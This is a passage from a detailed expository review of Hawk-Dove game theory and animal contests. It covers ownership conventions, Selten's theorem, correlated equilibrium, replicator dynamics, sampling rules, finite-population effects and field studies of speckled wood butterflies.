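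For differences in payoff, Maynard Smith and Parker had a better argument against the paradox, based on where evolution starts. In a war of attrition whose players ignore their roles, holding out uses up as much fitness, on average, as the average prize provides. An animal therefore gains by persisting if it values the prize more than average, and loses if it values it less. A common-sense mutant can invade such a population but a paradoxical one cannot, even though either convention would be stable once established.

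### When the roles are hard to see

Both contestants must agree on who has which role. Maynard Smith and Parker distinguished between animals being uncertain about a cue and the cue being a poor guide to who would win. If both animals can measure horn size accurately, it can settle a contest even if it hardly predicts the result of a fight. But if they misjudge it, each may believe that its own horns are larger, and they fight.

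In one of their models, animals are either large or small, and a large one always wins a fight against a small one. Each contestant judges its opponent to be smaller, equal or larger, and is wrong one time in three. With C at 2.5 times V, as in the standing example, the stable rule is to escalate against an opponent that seems smaller and to display against one that seems larger. An animal randomises only against an opponent that seems equal, escalating with a probability of 4 per cent by their formula.

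In another of their models, the difference becomes apparent during the contest. Two animals butt heads in rounds, and the loser of each round suffers increasing harm and decides whether to go on. If each is equally likely to win any round, the stable outcome is a mixture in which 28 per cent retreat after losing one round and 72 per cent continue for four rounds. If one of the two wins at least 70 per cent of rounds, every animal uses the same stopping rule. If the stronger always wins, the loser of the first round leaves at once.

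Finding out the roles may also take time and effort. Geritz models an "Assessor" that gives up some payoff to learn its role before acting. With V = 4 and C = 10, assessing is stable as long as it reduces the payoff by less than 1 per contest, since an Assessor gets 2 minus that reduction and a Dove that skips the assessment gets 1. Geritz warns that the model is crude for traits like strength, because it gives every animal an even chance of either role, while a strong animal usually meets weaker ones.

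Either convention is stable only if breaking it would lead to a sufficiently damaging fight. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981), Parker and Rubenstein called what an animal does when it actually fights its reserve strategy. But animals in a population that keeps to its convention don't normally fight, so selection can do little to keep the reserve strategy damaging.

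### Selten's theorem

Roles remove the mixed equilibrium from many games besides Hawk-Dove. Selten (1978) proved the general result in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts*, a working paper that a journal published two years later. If two opponents always have different roles, every evolutionarily stable strategy is pure, so an animal in a given role with given information always does the same thing. Selten notes that this holds even if an animal has incomplete information about its opponent's role.

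The proof depends on who meets whom. Suppose everyone plays Hawk 40 per cent of the time in both roles, and consider a mutant that always plays Hawk as owner but behaves like the others as intruder. Against the rest of the population it earns 1.2, as they do, because Hawk and Dove have equal payoffs there. The second ESS condition therefore applies, and it requires the mutant to do worse against its own kind than the ordinary animals do against it.

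When two mutants meet, the intruder behaves like any ordinary animal, so the owner earns 1.2 as usual. The intruder faces an owner that always plays Hawk, so it averages 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2, the same as an ordinary intruder would against that owner. Over both roles, mutants and ordinary animals each average zero against a mutant. The second condition gives another tie, so the mix is not an ESS.

In the game without roles, Hawks do worse when they become too common because they meet each other more often. A mutant that is more aggressive only as owner avoids this problem because its opponent is always an intruder. Selection therefore doesn't reduce its numbers, and they can drift upwards by chance. Once owners play Hawk more than 40 per cent of the time, intruders do better to play Dove. That makes Hawk the better choice for owners, and the population moves towards Bourgeois. If owners drift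 towards Dove instead, the population moves towards anti-Bourgeois.

The same steps work for any game and any mixture. An animal randomises at equilibrium only if the actions it mixes have equal payoffs in that role, so a mutant can always change the odds in that role without lowering its payoff. Geritz states that with two distinct roles, a strategy is an ESS if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any change of behaviour in either role lowers the payoff. The size and nature of the difference between the roles don't matter, as long as both players recognise it.

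The condition about roles does not always hold, though. An owner cannot meet another owner of the same territory, but two old animals or two large ones can easily meet. Kôno (2010), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Based on Bayesian Games*, shows that Selten's conclusion applies to each role separately. Behaviour must be pure in any role whose holders never meet each other, but a mixture can be stable in a role whose holders do. In his version of Hawk-Dove, each animal's behaviour depends only on its own role. If injury is equally harmful in both roles, randomising in both is stable only when animals meet others in their own role more often than they would under random pairing.

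### Traffic lights and correlated equilibrium

The economist Robert Aumann reached a closely related idea in 1974 while studying rational players. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, recount that he was then mainly interested in players who disagree about the odds of events such as horse races, and that another economist, Rosenthal, first used the term "correlated equilibrium". In a correlated equilibrium, chance picks a combination of actions, each player receives its own part as a suggestion, and no player gains by ignoring the suggestion while the others follow theirs. In a Nash equilibrium with mixed strategies, by contrast, each player randomises independently.

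Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used the game of Chicken as an example. Imagine two drivers who reach a crossing at the same time, with his payoffs:

| | Other driver stops | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 2 |
| Go | 7 | 0 |

A traffic light shows green to one driver at random and red to the other. The driver with the green light knows that the other will stop, so he gets 7 by going and 6 by stopping. The driver with the red light gets 2 by stopping and 0 by going. Obeying the light is in each driver's own interest, so no police are needed. The light works like prior arrival in contests between animals, and a town could just as well have red mean "go".

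With these payoffs, however, the drivers average 4.5 at the light, slightly less than the 4⅔ they would average if each stopped at random two times in three. Random drivers crash one time in nine, but they also sometimes both stop, which is worth 12 to the pair, while one going and one stopping is worth only 9. Aumann's signal avoids the crashes but still has both drivers stop some of the time. It picks at random among three outcomes (the first driver goes, the second goes, or both stop), and each driver learns only its own instruction. A driver told to go knows that the other will stop. A driver told to stop can't tell whether the other has the same instruction, so stopping earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and going earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5, which no mixture of the Nash equilibria can give to both. According to Forges and Ray, most people in recent laboratory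 experiments follow such recommendations.

In Hawk-Dove, two Doves share V, the same total that a Hawk wins against a Dove, so no signal can beat the plain convention's average payoff of 2. Aumann's conditions identify which signals animals would obey. Let h be the probability that a signal tells both to play Hawk, d the probability that it tells both to play Dove, and a the probability of each of the two opposite assignments. With V = 4 and C = 10, obeying "Hawk" requires 2a ≥ 3h and obeying "Dove" requires 3a ≥ 2d, so opposite instructions must be common enough relative to identical ones. If each animal independently plays Hawk 40 per cent of the time, then h = 0.16, a = 0.24 and d = 0.36, and both conditions hold with equality. Animals are then indifferent to obeying, the same weakness that Selten's proof relies on. *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell* (Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev, 2017)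 classifies all the symmetric correlated equilibria of two-strategy games like this one.

Shmida and Peleg (1997), in *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria are the Distributions of the ESS's*, connected ESSs to correlated equilibria. They showed that in Selten's model, with roles that don't affect the payoffs, the patterns of behaviour an ESS can produce are exactly the correlated equilibria that treat both players alike and in which disobeying the signal always lowers a player's payoff. Aumann derives correlated equilibrium by assuming that players start with the same view of the odds and each maximise their payoff given what they know. In the biological version, Shmida and Peleg write, nature supplies the correlating signal and natural selection makes obeying it worthwhile.

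Aumann's three-way signal has a biological counterpart. Suppose that before a contest chance makes each animal red, blue or yellow, never the same colour as its opponent, and that each knows only its own colour. If red animals go and the others stop, a red animal always meets one that stops. A blue animal is equally likely to meet red or yellow, so it faces the same odds as a driver told to stop. The average payoff is again 5. All the animals follow the same rule, and none of them randomises.

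### Animals that would always lose

These results assume that roles change from contest to contest. If a colour lasted for life, blue and yellow animals would always have to give way to red ones. Grafen (1987) argued in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that territory ownership often works like this. An intruder in a population that respects owners may remain an intruder until it dies.

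With V and C fixed at 4 and 10, a permanent intruder should still give way, because leaving earns zero and fighting a Hawk owner averages −3. Grafen argues that C cannot stay fixed, because an injury matters only through the future offspring the animal loses. If an animal that retreats can expect just one more offspring in its life, then C is only 1 even when the injury is fatal, and fighting the owner averages (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Respect for ownership also raises V, since whoever wins a territory is likely to keep it long. Both changes undermine the condition V < C that makes Bourgeois stable. Grafen calls the result the "desperado effect".

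His argument assumes that territories last, that animals need one to reproduce, and that vacancies are rare. If animals reproduce only on territories and no territory ever becomes vacant, the cost of fighting falls to zero and Bourgeois cannot be stable. The argument also applies to differences that affect fighting ability. An intruder with no other prospects should attack a stronger owner even if its chance of winning is small.

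Grafen calls an asymmetry divisive if respecting it creates individuals that are bound to lose from some point in their lives onwards. Adult size is divisive, because the smallest adult will never be the larger contestant. Giving way to older animals is not divisive, because a young animal that avoids injury will one day be old and win. Giving way to younger animals is divisive, because an old animal will never be young again and so has no future wins to protect by avoiding injury. The two conventions about age are therefore not equally stable, although they are in the simple game.

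This objection does not rule out conventions where less is at stake. Grafen accepts that ownership could settle disputes between speckled wood butterflies over patches of sunlight, which appear and vanish within hours. For long-lasting territories, he expects real fights, won by good fighters. Owners may seem to win more often than they do, because an intruder looking for a vacancy or a weak opponent will test and leave many owners before it seriously fights one. Observers may then mistake these peaceful retreats for respect for ownership, when the intruder was only gathering information.

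### When the payoffs depend on the behaviour

Kokko and colleagues accepted Grafen's point that V and C depend on what the population does, but questioned what follows from it. An owner that loses its territory becomes an intruder. If life without a territory is hopeless, both contestants have more at stake, so the argument does not determine which should be more aggressive. To find out, they built a self-consistent model, in which the value of a territory and the number of rivals result from the animals' behaviour instead of being fixed in advance.

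The model's population consists of territory owners and "floaters", which have no territory. Only owners breed, each producing one offspring per unit of time, and the young start life as floaters. Floaters take over territories whose owners die, and also inspect occupied ones. Owners defend with probability x and floaters challenge with probability y. If only one of the two is aggressive, it gets the territory, and if neither is, one of them gets it at random. If both are aggressive, they fight with even odds, and the loser may die. More fighting means more deaths, so fewer floaters are waiting for each vacancy.

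When floaters become more aggressive, more of them die and the survivors wait less time for a vacancy. This makes waiting peacefully more attractive, which limits aggression among floaters. When owners become more aggressive, the number of floaters also falls, but this makes a territory safer and more worth defending. Owners therefore never settle on a random mixture of aggressive and peaceful behaviour, although floaters can.

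Four outcomes can be stable. Everyone may fight, floaters may always give way, floaters may challenge only some of the time, or owners may always give way. A population in which nobody is aggressive is never stable. Let T and F be the rates at which owners and floaters die of causes other than fighting, k the chance that losing a fight is fatal, and s the number of occupied territories a floater inspects per unit of time. When floaters challenge only some of the time, they do so in a share of encounters equal to

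y = F[1 − (1 + k)T]/(k²sT).

With T = F = 0.5 and s = 10, floaters challenge in one encounter in ten if half of all lost fights are fatal. If only one in ten lost fights is fatal, the formula gives a number above 1, which means that floaters always challenge.

Floaters always give way to owners only if T is greater than 1/(1 + k). Under full respect, a floater's expected number of offspring is a fraction T of an owner's, so a high death rate among owners gives a floater more to lose by risking a fight. Even if every lost fight is fatal, T has to exceed one half, and any population with T above 1 dies out in this model. Complete respect therefore requires owners to die quickly. As T approaches zero and vacancies disappear, everyone fights, as Grafen argued. The disagreement concerns the wide range in between, where partial respect is possible without any difference in strength.

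The paradoxical convention is also stable wherever full or partial respect is. Maynard Smith had suggested that it would defeat itself, because animals that kept displacing one another would have no time to breed. The model includes this effect, and the convention is still stable. Kokko and colleagues therefore asked which outcome a population would reach if it started with no respect for ownership. They drew 1,000 random sets of death rates, risks and inspection rates, and followed evolution from that starting point.

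| Outcome | Runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Everyone continues to fight | 398 |
| Floaters give way always or sometimes | 592 |
| Owners give way to floaters | 10 |

In the ten paradoxical runs, owners died of causes other than fighting at an average of 44 times the rate of floaters, which Kokko and colleagues consider extremely unlikely in nature. The other two figures are weaker evidence about real species, because the random draws gave every combination of parameters equal weight, even those that may be rare among animals. The outcome also depends on the starting point, because a population that began close to the paradoxical convention could stay there.

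Kokko and colleagues also tested Grafen's alternative, that owners win because they are stronger. They assumed that half of all animals are born strong and that strong animals win every fight against weak ones. Strong animals accumulated on the territories, so that 94 per cent of owners were strong but only 48 per cent of floaters. Floaters challenged owners in about 23 per cent of encounters, compared with 40 per cent when all animals were equally strong. In this example, differences in strength reinforced an existing respect for ownership. In other cases, they shifted a population from constant fighting to partial respect.

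The floaters' random challenges do not contradict Selten's theorem, even though an owner and a floater always have different roles. The theorem applies to contests with fixed payoffs, in which animals in the same role never affect each other. In this model, floaters never fight one another, but they compete for the same vacancies. A floater that challenges more often than the rest changes how long the others have to wait, which is enough to restore the rare-type advantage that clear roles had removed.

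## How populations move, and when they split into Hawks and Doves, 1978 to 2025

To test whether a strategy is an ESS, we imagine a population that already plays it and work out whether a few mutants could spread. The test doesn't show how a population far from the balance would change, or whether it would ever get there. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, answered these questions with equations for how the share of each type changes over time. In the Hawk-Dove game, a single population settles at the 40 per cent mixture, but two groups that meet only each other move away from it until one is all Hawk and the other all Dove.

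### The replicator equation

Suppose that each animal plays Hawk or Dove all its life and that its offspring do the same. Let x be the share of Hawks, F_H the rate at which each Hawk adds offspring, and F the average of that rate over the whole population. The number of Hawks grows at the rate F_H and the population at the rate F, so the share of Hawks changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(F_H − F).

This is the replicator equation. A type that does better than average becomes more common, at a rate proportional to its lead. Offspring that animals would have had without any contests raise F_H and F equally, so they cancel out. Taylor and Jonker noted that inheritance is one possible mechanism, and that individuals might instead switch to strategies that are doing well. Researchers later used the same equations to describe learning programs.

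With only two types, a Hawk's lead over the average is (1 − x) times its lead over a Dove, which is (V − Cx)/2. The equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(V − Cx)/2.

For V = 4 and C = 10, the Hawk share x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(2 − 5x). The rate is 0.16 at 20 per cent Hawks, so Hawks increase, and −0.315 at 70 per cent, so they decrease. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either type is scarce, because a scarce type has few members to reproduce.

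The share of Hawks, x, stops changing when there are no Hawks, when all animals are Hawks, or when x = V/C. The first two states last only until a few individuals of the missing type appear. The share moves to V/C from every other starting point, as *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (2016) also concludes. Close to V/C, the remaining gap shrinks at the rate V(C − V)/(2C), or 1.2 in the example. If each animal has one contest per unit of time on average, the gap halves about every 0.58 units. Payoffs a hundred times smaller would make the change a hundred times slower without altering its direction.

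Taylor and Jonker proved that a population returns to an ESS after a small disturbance, provided that the ESS has no ties of the kind that undermined Retaliator. Their proof assumes that births and deaths happen continuously. If the animals instead breed all at once, in separate generations, a population can overshoot the balance by more each time, as Taylor and Jonker showed with a three-strategy game. This does not happen in the Hawk-Dove game. If each animal has ten offspring besides those it gains or loses in contests, a population near the balance of 40 per cent Hawks closes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap in each generation.

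They also found that a population can return to a mixture that is not an ESS. In one of their examples, a mixture of three types faces invaders of the first two types in nearly equal numbers. The invaders do better on average than the residents, so the mixture fails the ESS test. But one type of invader does much better than the other, so the proportions among the invaders change, and the population circles back to the original mixture. The invaders could keep their lead only if the more successful type shared its gains with the other. With only two strategies, as in the Hawk-Dove game, an ESS is the same as a stable point of the equation.

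### Two groups that meet only each other

Now suppose that there are two groups, and that each animal meets only members of the other group. Both groups face the same payoffs and have the same abilities. Let x be the share of Hawks in the first group and y the share in the second. An animal's chance of meeting a Hawk now depends on the other group, so the equations are

- dx/dt = x(1 − x)(V − Cy)/2
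- dy/dt = y(1 − y)(V − Cx)/2.

The only difference from the single population is that y has replaced x in the last bracket of the first equation, and the reverse in the second. If both groups have 40 per cent Hawks, both brackets are zero and nothing changes. To see whether this balance can last, let u = x − V/C and v = y − V/C be the two groups' distances from it, and let r = V(C − V)/(2C). When u and v are small, the equations reduce to

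- du/dt = −rv
- dv/dt = −ru.

Adding the two equations shows that the sum u + v shrinks at the rate r, and subtracting them shows that the difference u − v grows at the same rate. The rates −r and +r are the system's eigenvalues, and a point with one negative and one positive eigenvalue is called a saddle. It resembles a mountain pass, where a ball rolls along the ridge towards its lowest point and then off to one side. In the example r is 1.2, so a small difference between the groups doubles every 0.58 units of time, the same time a small gap takes to halve in a single population.

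The table follows two groups that start with 41 and 39 per cent Hawks.

| Time | Hawks in first group | Hawks in second group | Contests that become fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 39% | 16.0% |
| 1 | 43.3% | 36.7% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 51.1% | 29.6% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 71.9% | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At the start, a Hawk in the first group has a lead of only (4 − 3.9)/2 = 0.05 over a Dove, because slightly fewer than 40 per cent of its opponents are Hawks. In the second group, a Hawk is behind by the same amount. The number of fights barely changes until time 2, but by time 4 the split is nearly complete.

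In a single population, extra Hawks hurt one another, so their number falls again. When animals from two separate groups meet only members of the other group, extra Hawks in one group harm the other group instead, and Hawks there suffer most. The other group therefore becomes more dovish, which lets Hawks in the first group do better and increase further. These changes reinforce each other until one group is all Hawks and the other is all Doves.

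Hawks still have an advantage throughout when they are rare among an animal's opponents. A type is not harmed by being common within its own group. In a single population, the opponents and the group are the same animals, so the distinction makes no difference.

The split ends nearly all fighting, but only the Hawks gain from it. At the 40 per cent balance, each group averages 1.2 per contest. After the split, the Hawks average 4 and the Doves 0. A Dove still cannot gain by playing Hawk, because it would then average −3.

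Under these equations, the group that starts with more Hawks always becomes the Hawk group, however small its lead and even if neither group is stronger or hungrier. If the groups start with 70 and 69 per cent Hawks, both shares fall at first because both groups have too many Hawks. Once the second group's share drops below 40 per cent, the first group's rises towards 100. Making the lead ten times smaller delays the split by about 1.9 units of time. Two groups with exactly equal shares would stay equal and settle at 40 per cent, but any chance birth or death would give one group the lead and start a split.

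The two groups can also be the same animals in two roles. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, note that the two-group equations give essentially the same results for a single population whose members can tell who arrived first. If x is the share of owners that play Hawk and y the share of intruders that do, the split with Hawk owners and Dove intruders is Bourgeois, and the reverse is anti-Bourgeois. This process underlies Selten's result that a mixture cannot be an ESS when opponents always have different roles. The unequal payoffs matter less here, because an animal that is the owner half the time averages 2.

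Many real groups mix to some extent. Suppose that a fraction k of each animal's contests are against the other group and the rest are against its own. The difference between the groups changes at the rate (2k − 1)r, so it shrinks when k is below one half and grows when k is above it. For V = 4 and C = 10, the split is complete if at least 60 per cent of contests are between the groups, and partial if the figure is between 50 and 60 per cent. At 55 per cent, for example, one group becomes all Dove but the other stops at 89 per cent Hawk, because its members still meet one another often enough that Hawks would do worse than Doves if they became any more common.

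### When agents judge by a few trials

Under the replicator equation, the action with the higher current payoff becomes more common. Many other rules share this property, and Arigapudi and colleagues call all such rules monotone. They credit the 2011 paper *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* with proving that, under any monotone rule and from almost any starting point, two groups split, one into Hawks and the other into Doves. The paper also found the contrast between one group and two in laboratory experiments with people.

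They doubted that the result fits markets such as housing. Buyers bargain only with sellers, and each person can be stubborn or flexible about the price. If the monotone prediction held, either all buyers or all sellers would be stubborn, the other side would always give in, and bargaining would never fail. In practice it often fails, and when it succeeds the two sides usually share the gains fairly evenly.

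A monotone rule requires people to respond to the true average payoff of each action, which they can rarely observe. Arigapudi and colleagues therefore studied newcomers who try each action a few times, each time against a new opponent, and then keep the one with the higher average payoff. Economists call this a best experienced payoff rule. The split into Hawks and Doves is a strict Nash equilibrium, and Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019) showed in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* that under such rules a population can move away even from an equilibrium of this kind.

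With V = 4 and C = 10, two trials of each action are enough to undo the split. Suppose nearly everyone in the first group is a Hawk and nearly everyone in the second is a Dove. In the model, both sides of a fight get the average result, −3.

A newcomer to the second group gets nothing from its two trials as a Dove and usually loses 3 in each of its two trials as a Hawk. But if one of its opponents in the Hawk trials is one of the first group's few Doves, it gets −3 and 4, an average of 0.5. It then stays a Hawk, because Hawk looks better than Dove.

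Newcomers to the first group make the opposite mistake. A newcomer usually gets 4 for playing Hawk and 2 for playing Dove, but a single meeting with a rare Hawk lowers its Hawk average to 0.5, so it stays a Dove.

If 1 per cent of one group are exceptions, about 2 per cent of newcomers to the other group meet one during their Hawk trials and become exceptions too. The exceptions multiply in both groups until the split disappears. From any start other than a perfect split, both groups settle at about 42 per cent Hawk, the share a single population would reach under this rule. Each group then contains lifelong Hawks and lifelong Doves, although they all chose their action in the same way.

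With three trials, the two groups split into Hawks and Doves again. A newcomer to the Dove group that meets one rare Dove in three Hawk trials averages (−3 − 3 + 4)/3, or about −0.7, so Dove still looks better. One bad experience can still turn a newcomer to the Hawk group into a Dove, but such exceptions can multiply only if a single unusual encounter can change a newcomer's choice in both groups.

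The general condition allows newcomers to make different numbers of trials. A newcomer to the Dove group becomes a Hawk after a single surprise if it makes fewer than (C + V)/(C − V) trials of each action, and a newcomer to the Hawk group becomes a Dove after a single surprise if it makes no more than (C + V)/V. In the example, these limits are 2.33 and 3.5. Let a be the average number of trials per newcomer, counting zero for anyone outside the first limit, and b the same average for the second limit. Both splits are unstable if ab is greater than 1 and stable if it is less than 1.

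When V is less than a third of C, the first limit is below 2, so only newcomers that try each action once can become Hawks by mistake. The split can still be unstable if other newcomers try each action more times. With V = 2 and C = 10, if half the newcomers try each action once and half try it five times, a is 0.5 and b is 3. Their product is 1.5, so the groups do not stay split.

When V is nearly as large as C, the outcome can depend on where the groups start. With two trials, the split still disappears. With 3 to 19 trials, the split and an equal mixture in both groups are both stable, and with 20 or more, the equal mixture is unstable.

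Arigapudi and colleagues also considered newcomers who know the payoffs, observe a few opponents and choose the best reply to that sample. If all newcomers observe the same number of opponents, and at least two, the groups always split. Differences in how many they observe can prevent the split. When V/C = 0.25, and 75 per cent of newcomers observe one opponent while the rest observe two, both splits are stable. If the rest observe three instead, neither split is stable and both groups converge on the same mixture. The larger sample gives these newcomers more chances to see a rare Hawk, and at this value of V/C one Hawk among three opponents is still enough to make Dove the better reply.

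A numerical survey measured how often these exceptions occur across 360 combinations of payoffs and sample sizes. When newcomers judged by their own trials, the groups split in about half the cases and settled at equal mixtures in about 40 per cent. When they observed opponents and knew the payoffs, the groups split in 90 per cent. These percentages depend on which combinations the survey included, so they do not estimate how often real groups split. Arigapudi and Heller's *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* (2025), the published version, concentrates on the rule based on trials.

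### Randomisers among Hawks and Doves

Once two groups have split, everyone in a group does the same thing. In a single population at the 40 per cent balance, the members may randomise or have fixed types. Taylor and Jonker noted that their equations do not distinguish between these two cases.

To compare the two, we can put them in the same population. Suppose it contains lifelong Hawks, lifelong Doves and randomisers that play Hawk with probability V/C. If animals play Hawk in a share h of all cases, the calculation that showed the mixture to be an ESS also gives a randomiser's lead over the population average:

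(C/2)(V/C − h)².

Randomisers therefore do better than average whenever the population is off balance. Doves do even better than randomisers when there is too much Hawk play, and Hawks do when there is too little, but on average the fixed types do worse. When the population is in balance, randomisers have no advantage.

In an infinite population, this advantage disappears before one type can replace the others. With V = 4 and C = 10, a population that starts with equal thirds of the three types plays Hawk 46.7 per cent of the time. As the frequency of Hawk play falls to 40 per cent, Hawks fall to 26.5 per cent of the population and Doves rise to 39.7 per cent, while randomisers increase only from 33.3 to 33.8 per cent. All three types then earn 1.2, so the composition stops changing. A different starting composition would have led to a different final one. *Evolutionary games* (2018) states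 more generally that every mixed strategy present at the start persists indefinitely.

### What chance changes in a finite population

In a finite population, chance births and deaths keep pushing the frequency of Hawk play away from V/C, and animals that randomise gain a little each time. According to *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, Maynard Smith argued in 1988 that a finite population is more likely to end up with a mixed ESS, in which every animal randomises, than with genetically fixed Hawks and Doves.

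Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, examined the question in a series of models, ending with a finite Hawk-Dove population. They agreed that natural selection acts differently on populations of randomisers and populations of pure strategists, though only in subtle ways. In their simulations, randomisers were more likely to take over than by chance alone, but their success never became certain, however large the population.

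That was puzzling, because selection usually overcomes chance in large populations. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* explains it mathematically. In its model, two animals drawn at random compare payoffs and one replaces the other, with the one that has the higher payoff slightly more likely to survive. In a larger population, chance changes the number of randomisers more slowly. But it also pushes the population less far off balance, which weakens selection for randomisers, because they have an advantage only when the population is off balance. Both effects shrink in proportion to the size of the population, so their relative strength stays the same.

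For C = 2V, where the balance is 50 per cent Hawk, the analysis gives an exact formula for large populations. If the three types start in equal numbers, randomisers have about a 51 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 33 per cent if selection had no effect. Otherwise they die out and leave a population of half Hawks and half Doves.

Randomisers have a much clearer advantage once they are common. Suppose they make up 98 per cent of the population, with 1 per cent Hawks and 1 per cent Doves. If selection had no effect, the fixed types would replace them about one time in 50, but the formula gives only about one time in 1,800. A single randomiser in a population of Hawks and Doves is about 1.7 times as likely to take over as it would be by chance. If mutations kept producing all three types, and no others, randomisers would therefore dominate in the long run.

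*The Evolution of Strategy Variation* gives less support to Maynard Smith's view. It finds that finite population size has effects both for and against a population of randomisers, with similar strength. In its simulations, such populations evolved much less often than earlier studies had reported.

The case for randomisers also depends on their playing Hawk with exactly the right probability. The 2026 analysis includes mutants whose probabilities differ slightly. If every animal plays Hawk less often than the balance requires, selection moves a large population very close to the right probability. If lifelong Hawks are also present, they already supply much of the Hawk play, so the other animals gain little by correcting their own probability. Selection towards the right probability is then weak and does not strengthen with population size. The other animals can drift far from that probability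 by chance, leaving the population divided into distinct types.

A large population that has lost its randomisers may stay divided into Hawks and Doves until a new mutant appears. When three strategies compete, chance eliminates one of them in a time roughly proportional to population size. If two remain, one more aggressive than the equilibrium mix and one less, each recovers whenever it becomes rare, so the time until chance eliminates one of them grows exponentially with population size.

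## Tests in animals and microbes, 1978 to the present

An animal that fights in some contests and retreats in others may be randomising, as the mixed equilibrium requires. In 1979 Maynard Smith pointed out that randomising is hard to distinguish from a conditional strategy, a fixed rule that depends on the animal's condition, such as "fight if large". Suppose V = 4 and C = 10, size doesn't affect who wins a fight, and the largest 40 per cent of animals play Hawk. An observer who doesn't measure the animals will count as many Hawks and as many fights as in a population of randomisers.

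If size affects fights, the difference can show up in the payoffs. Suppose the larger animal always wins a fight and the smaller one is always injured, and each animal knows its own size but can't judge its opponent's. If a share h of the population plays Hawk, the smallest Hawk loses to every other Hawk and averages (1 − h)V − hC. As a Dove it would average (1 − h)V/2. These payoffs are equal when h = V/(V + 2C), so the largest sixth of the animals play Hawk. The Hawks average 2.8 per contest and the Doves 1.7, but no Dove can gain by switching, because it would lose every fight. At the mixed equilibrium, both actions earn 1.2.

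Equal payoffs therefore suggest a mixture, while unequal payoffs suggest a conditional strategy. An experimenter can also change an animal's condition, for example by making it seem larger, and see whether the outcome changes. Changing the proportions of the two behaviours shows whether the rarer one does better, but this alone doesn't prove that animals randomise, because in the example the size at which fighting is worthwhile also depends on how many others are fighting.

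### Butterflies in patches of sunlight

The best-known test of whether ownership alone can settle a contest came about by chance. In the summer of 1976, the biologist Nick Davies had just finished a doctorate on pied wagtails, which had been too hard to catch for an experiment he had planned. He turned to the speckled wood butterflies around his home in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, as he recalls in an interview, *Revisiting Davies 1978* (Sridhar, 2018). Some males perched in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and chased away intruders, while others patrolled the canopy for females. Davies marked several hundred butterflies with felt-tip pens and watched them for about five weeks.

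Whenever Davies removed an owner, a male from the canopy took over the patch. He then released the old owner, and the newcomer won every time, even if it had held the patch for only a minute or two and the old owner had held it for several hours. The contests lasted a few seconds. Because the same male could win as owner and lose as intruder, a permanent difference in strength could not explain the results. To check that time in the net had not weakened the old owners, he released some onto empty patches, which they quickly reoccupied. Theorists welcomed the study as an example of the Bourgeois strategy.

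The check was incomplete, because a butterfly fit enough to occupy an empty patch may still be too weak to win a contest. Other biologists suggested that the removed males lost because they had cooled in the net while their rivals warmed in the sun. Davies had not considered this, since males in the canopy were also in warm sunshine.

Later observations of the same species contradicted his main result. *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (Wickman and Wiklund, 1983) describes filmed fights between males over sunlit patches that lasted much longer, averaging 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days. Wickman and Wiklund also found that an owner that left for a while could win its patch back from a newcomer, according to *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?* (Takeuchi, 2016), a review of butterfly contests.

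In *Residency effects in animal contests*, Kemp and Wiklund (2004) reported experiments on two populations of speckled wood butterflies. They concluded that the butterflies do not use ownership as an arbitrary cue, and that body temperature does not decide their contests. Their results suggested that naturally more aggressive males gradually come to hold the patches, and that each win makes the next more likely. Past wins also help to establish the pecking order among hens. If winning has this effect, even animals that start out alike can come to differ.

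*Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that among males that had never fought before, the more active and exploratory ones were more likely to win, while age and body measurements had little effect. The experimenter's marks may also affect who wins. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* describes an experiment in which speckled woods marked with a red dot won more often than those marked with a green one. Davies had used several colours, and he told Sridhar that he should have checked whether they affected the results.

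Davies now thinks he accepted the idea of an arbitrary convention too quickly. His explanation is that the patches were not worth a serious fight, because most males from the canopy got one if they waited. The patches did have some value, since the resident got about twice as many matings when Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, put two males and a single sunlit patch in a large enclosure. But a low value explains only why the contests were short, not why the newcomer always won. Two males with little to gain should both be reluctant to fight, and each should then win about half the time, so some difference between them must still have decided the contest.

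Kokko and colleagues argue that experiments like these often measure the wrong thing. The theory concerns whether an intruder is willing to fight, but most studies record only who wins. In Kemp and Wiklund's experiments, contests always started at once, as one would expect if intruders did not respect ownership and lost because the stronger males already held the patches. Other studies may underestimate respect for ownership by leaving out contests in which the intruder simply left. One study of cichlid fish excluded 95 per cent of its cases for this reason.

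Takeuchi doubts that male butterflies are playing a Hawk-Dove game. They have no weapons, and nobody has measured how much a chase harms them. They may be unable to tell in flight whether another butterfly is male or female. Each may chase the other in the hope that it is a female, and leave when that seems unlikely. If so, the winner is the male that gives up last. This could explain the chases without any convention about ownership, but it doesn't explain why owners persist longer. They may do so because the risks of a chase, such as being caught by a predator, fall the longer a male has stayed in a place.

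In other species, owners may have more to fight for. Davies told Sridhar about an experiment in which John Krebs removed great tits from their territories and let newcomers stay for various lengths of time before releasing the old owners. The longer a newcomer had stayed, the harder it was to evict. This would be expected if birds value a territory more as they get to know it, whereas under a pure convention only whether a bird is the owner or the intruder should matter. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners usually win because they are stronger or value the resource more.

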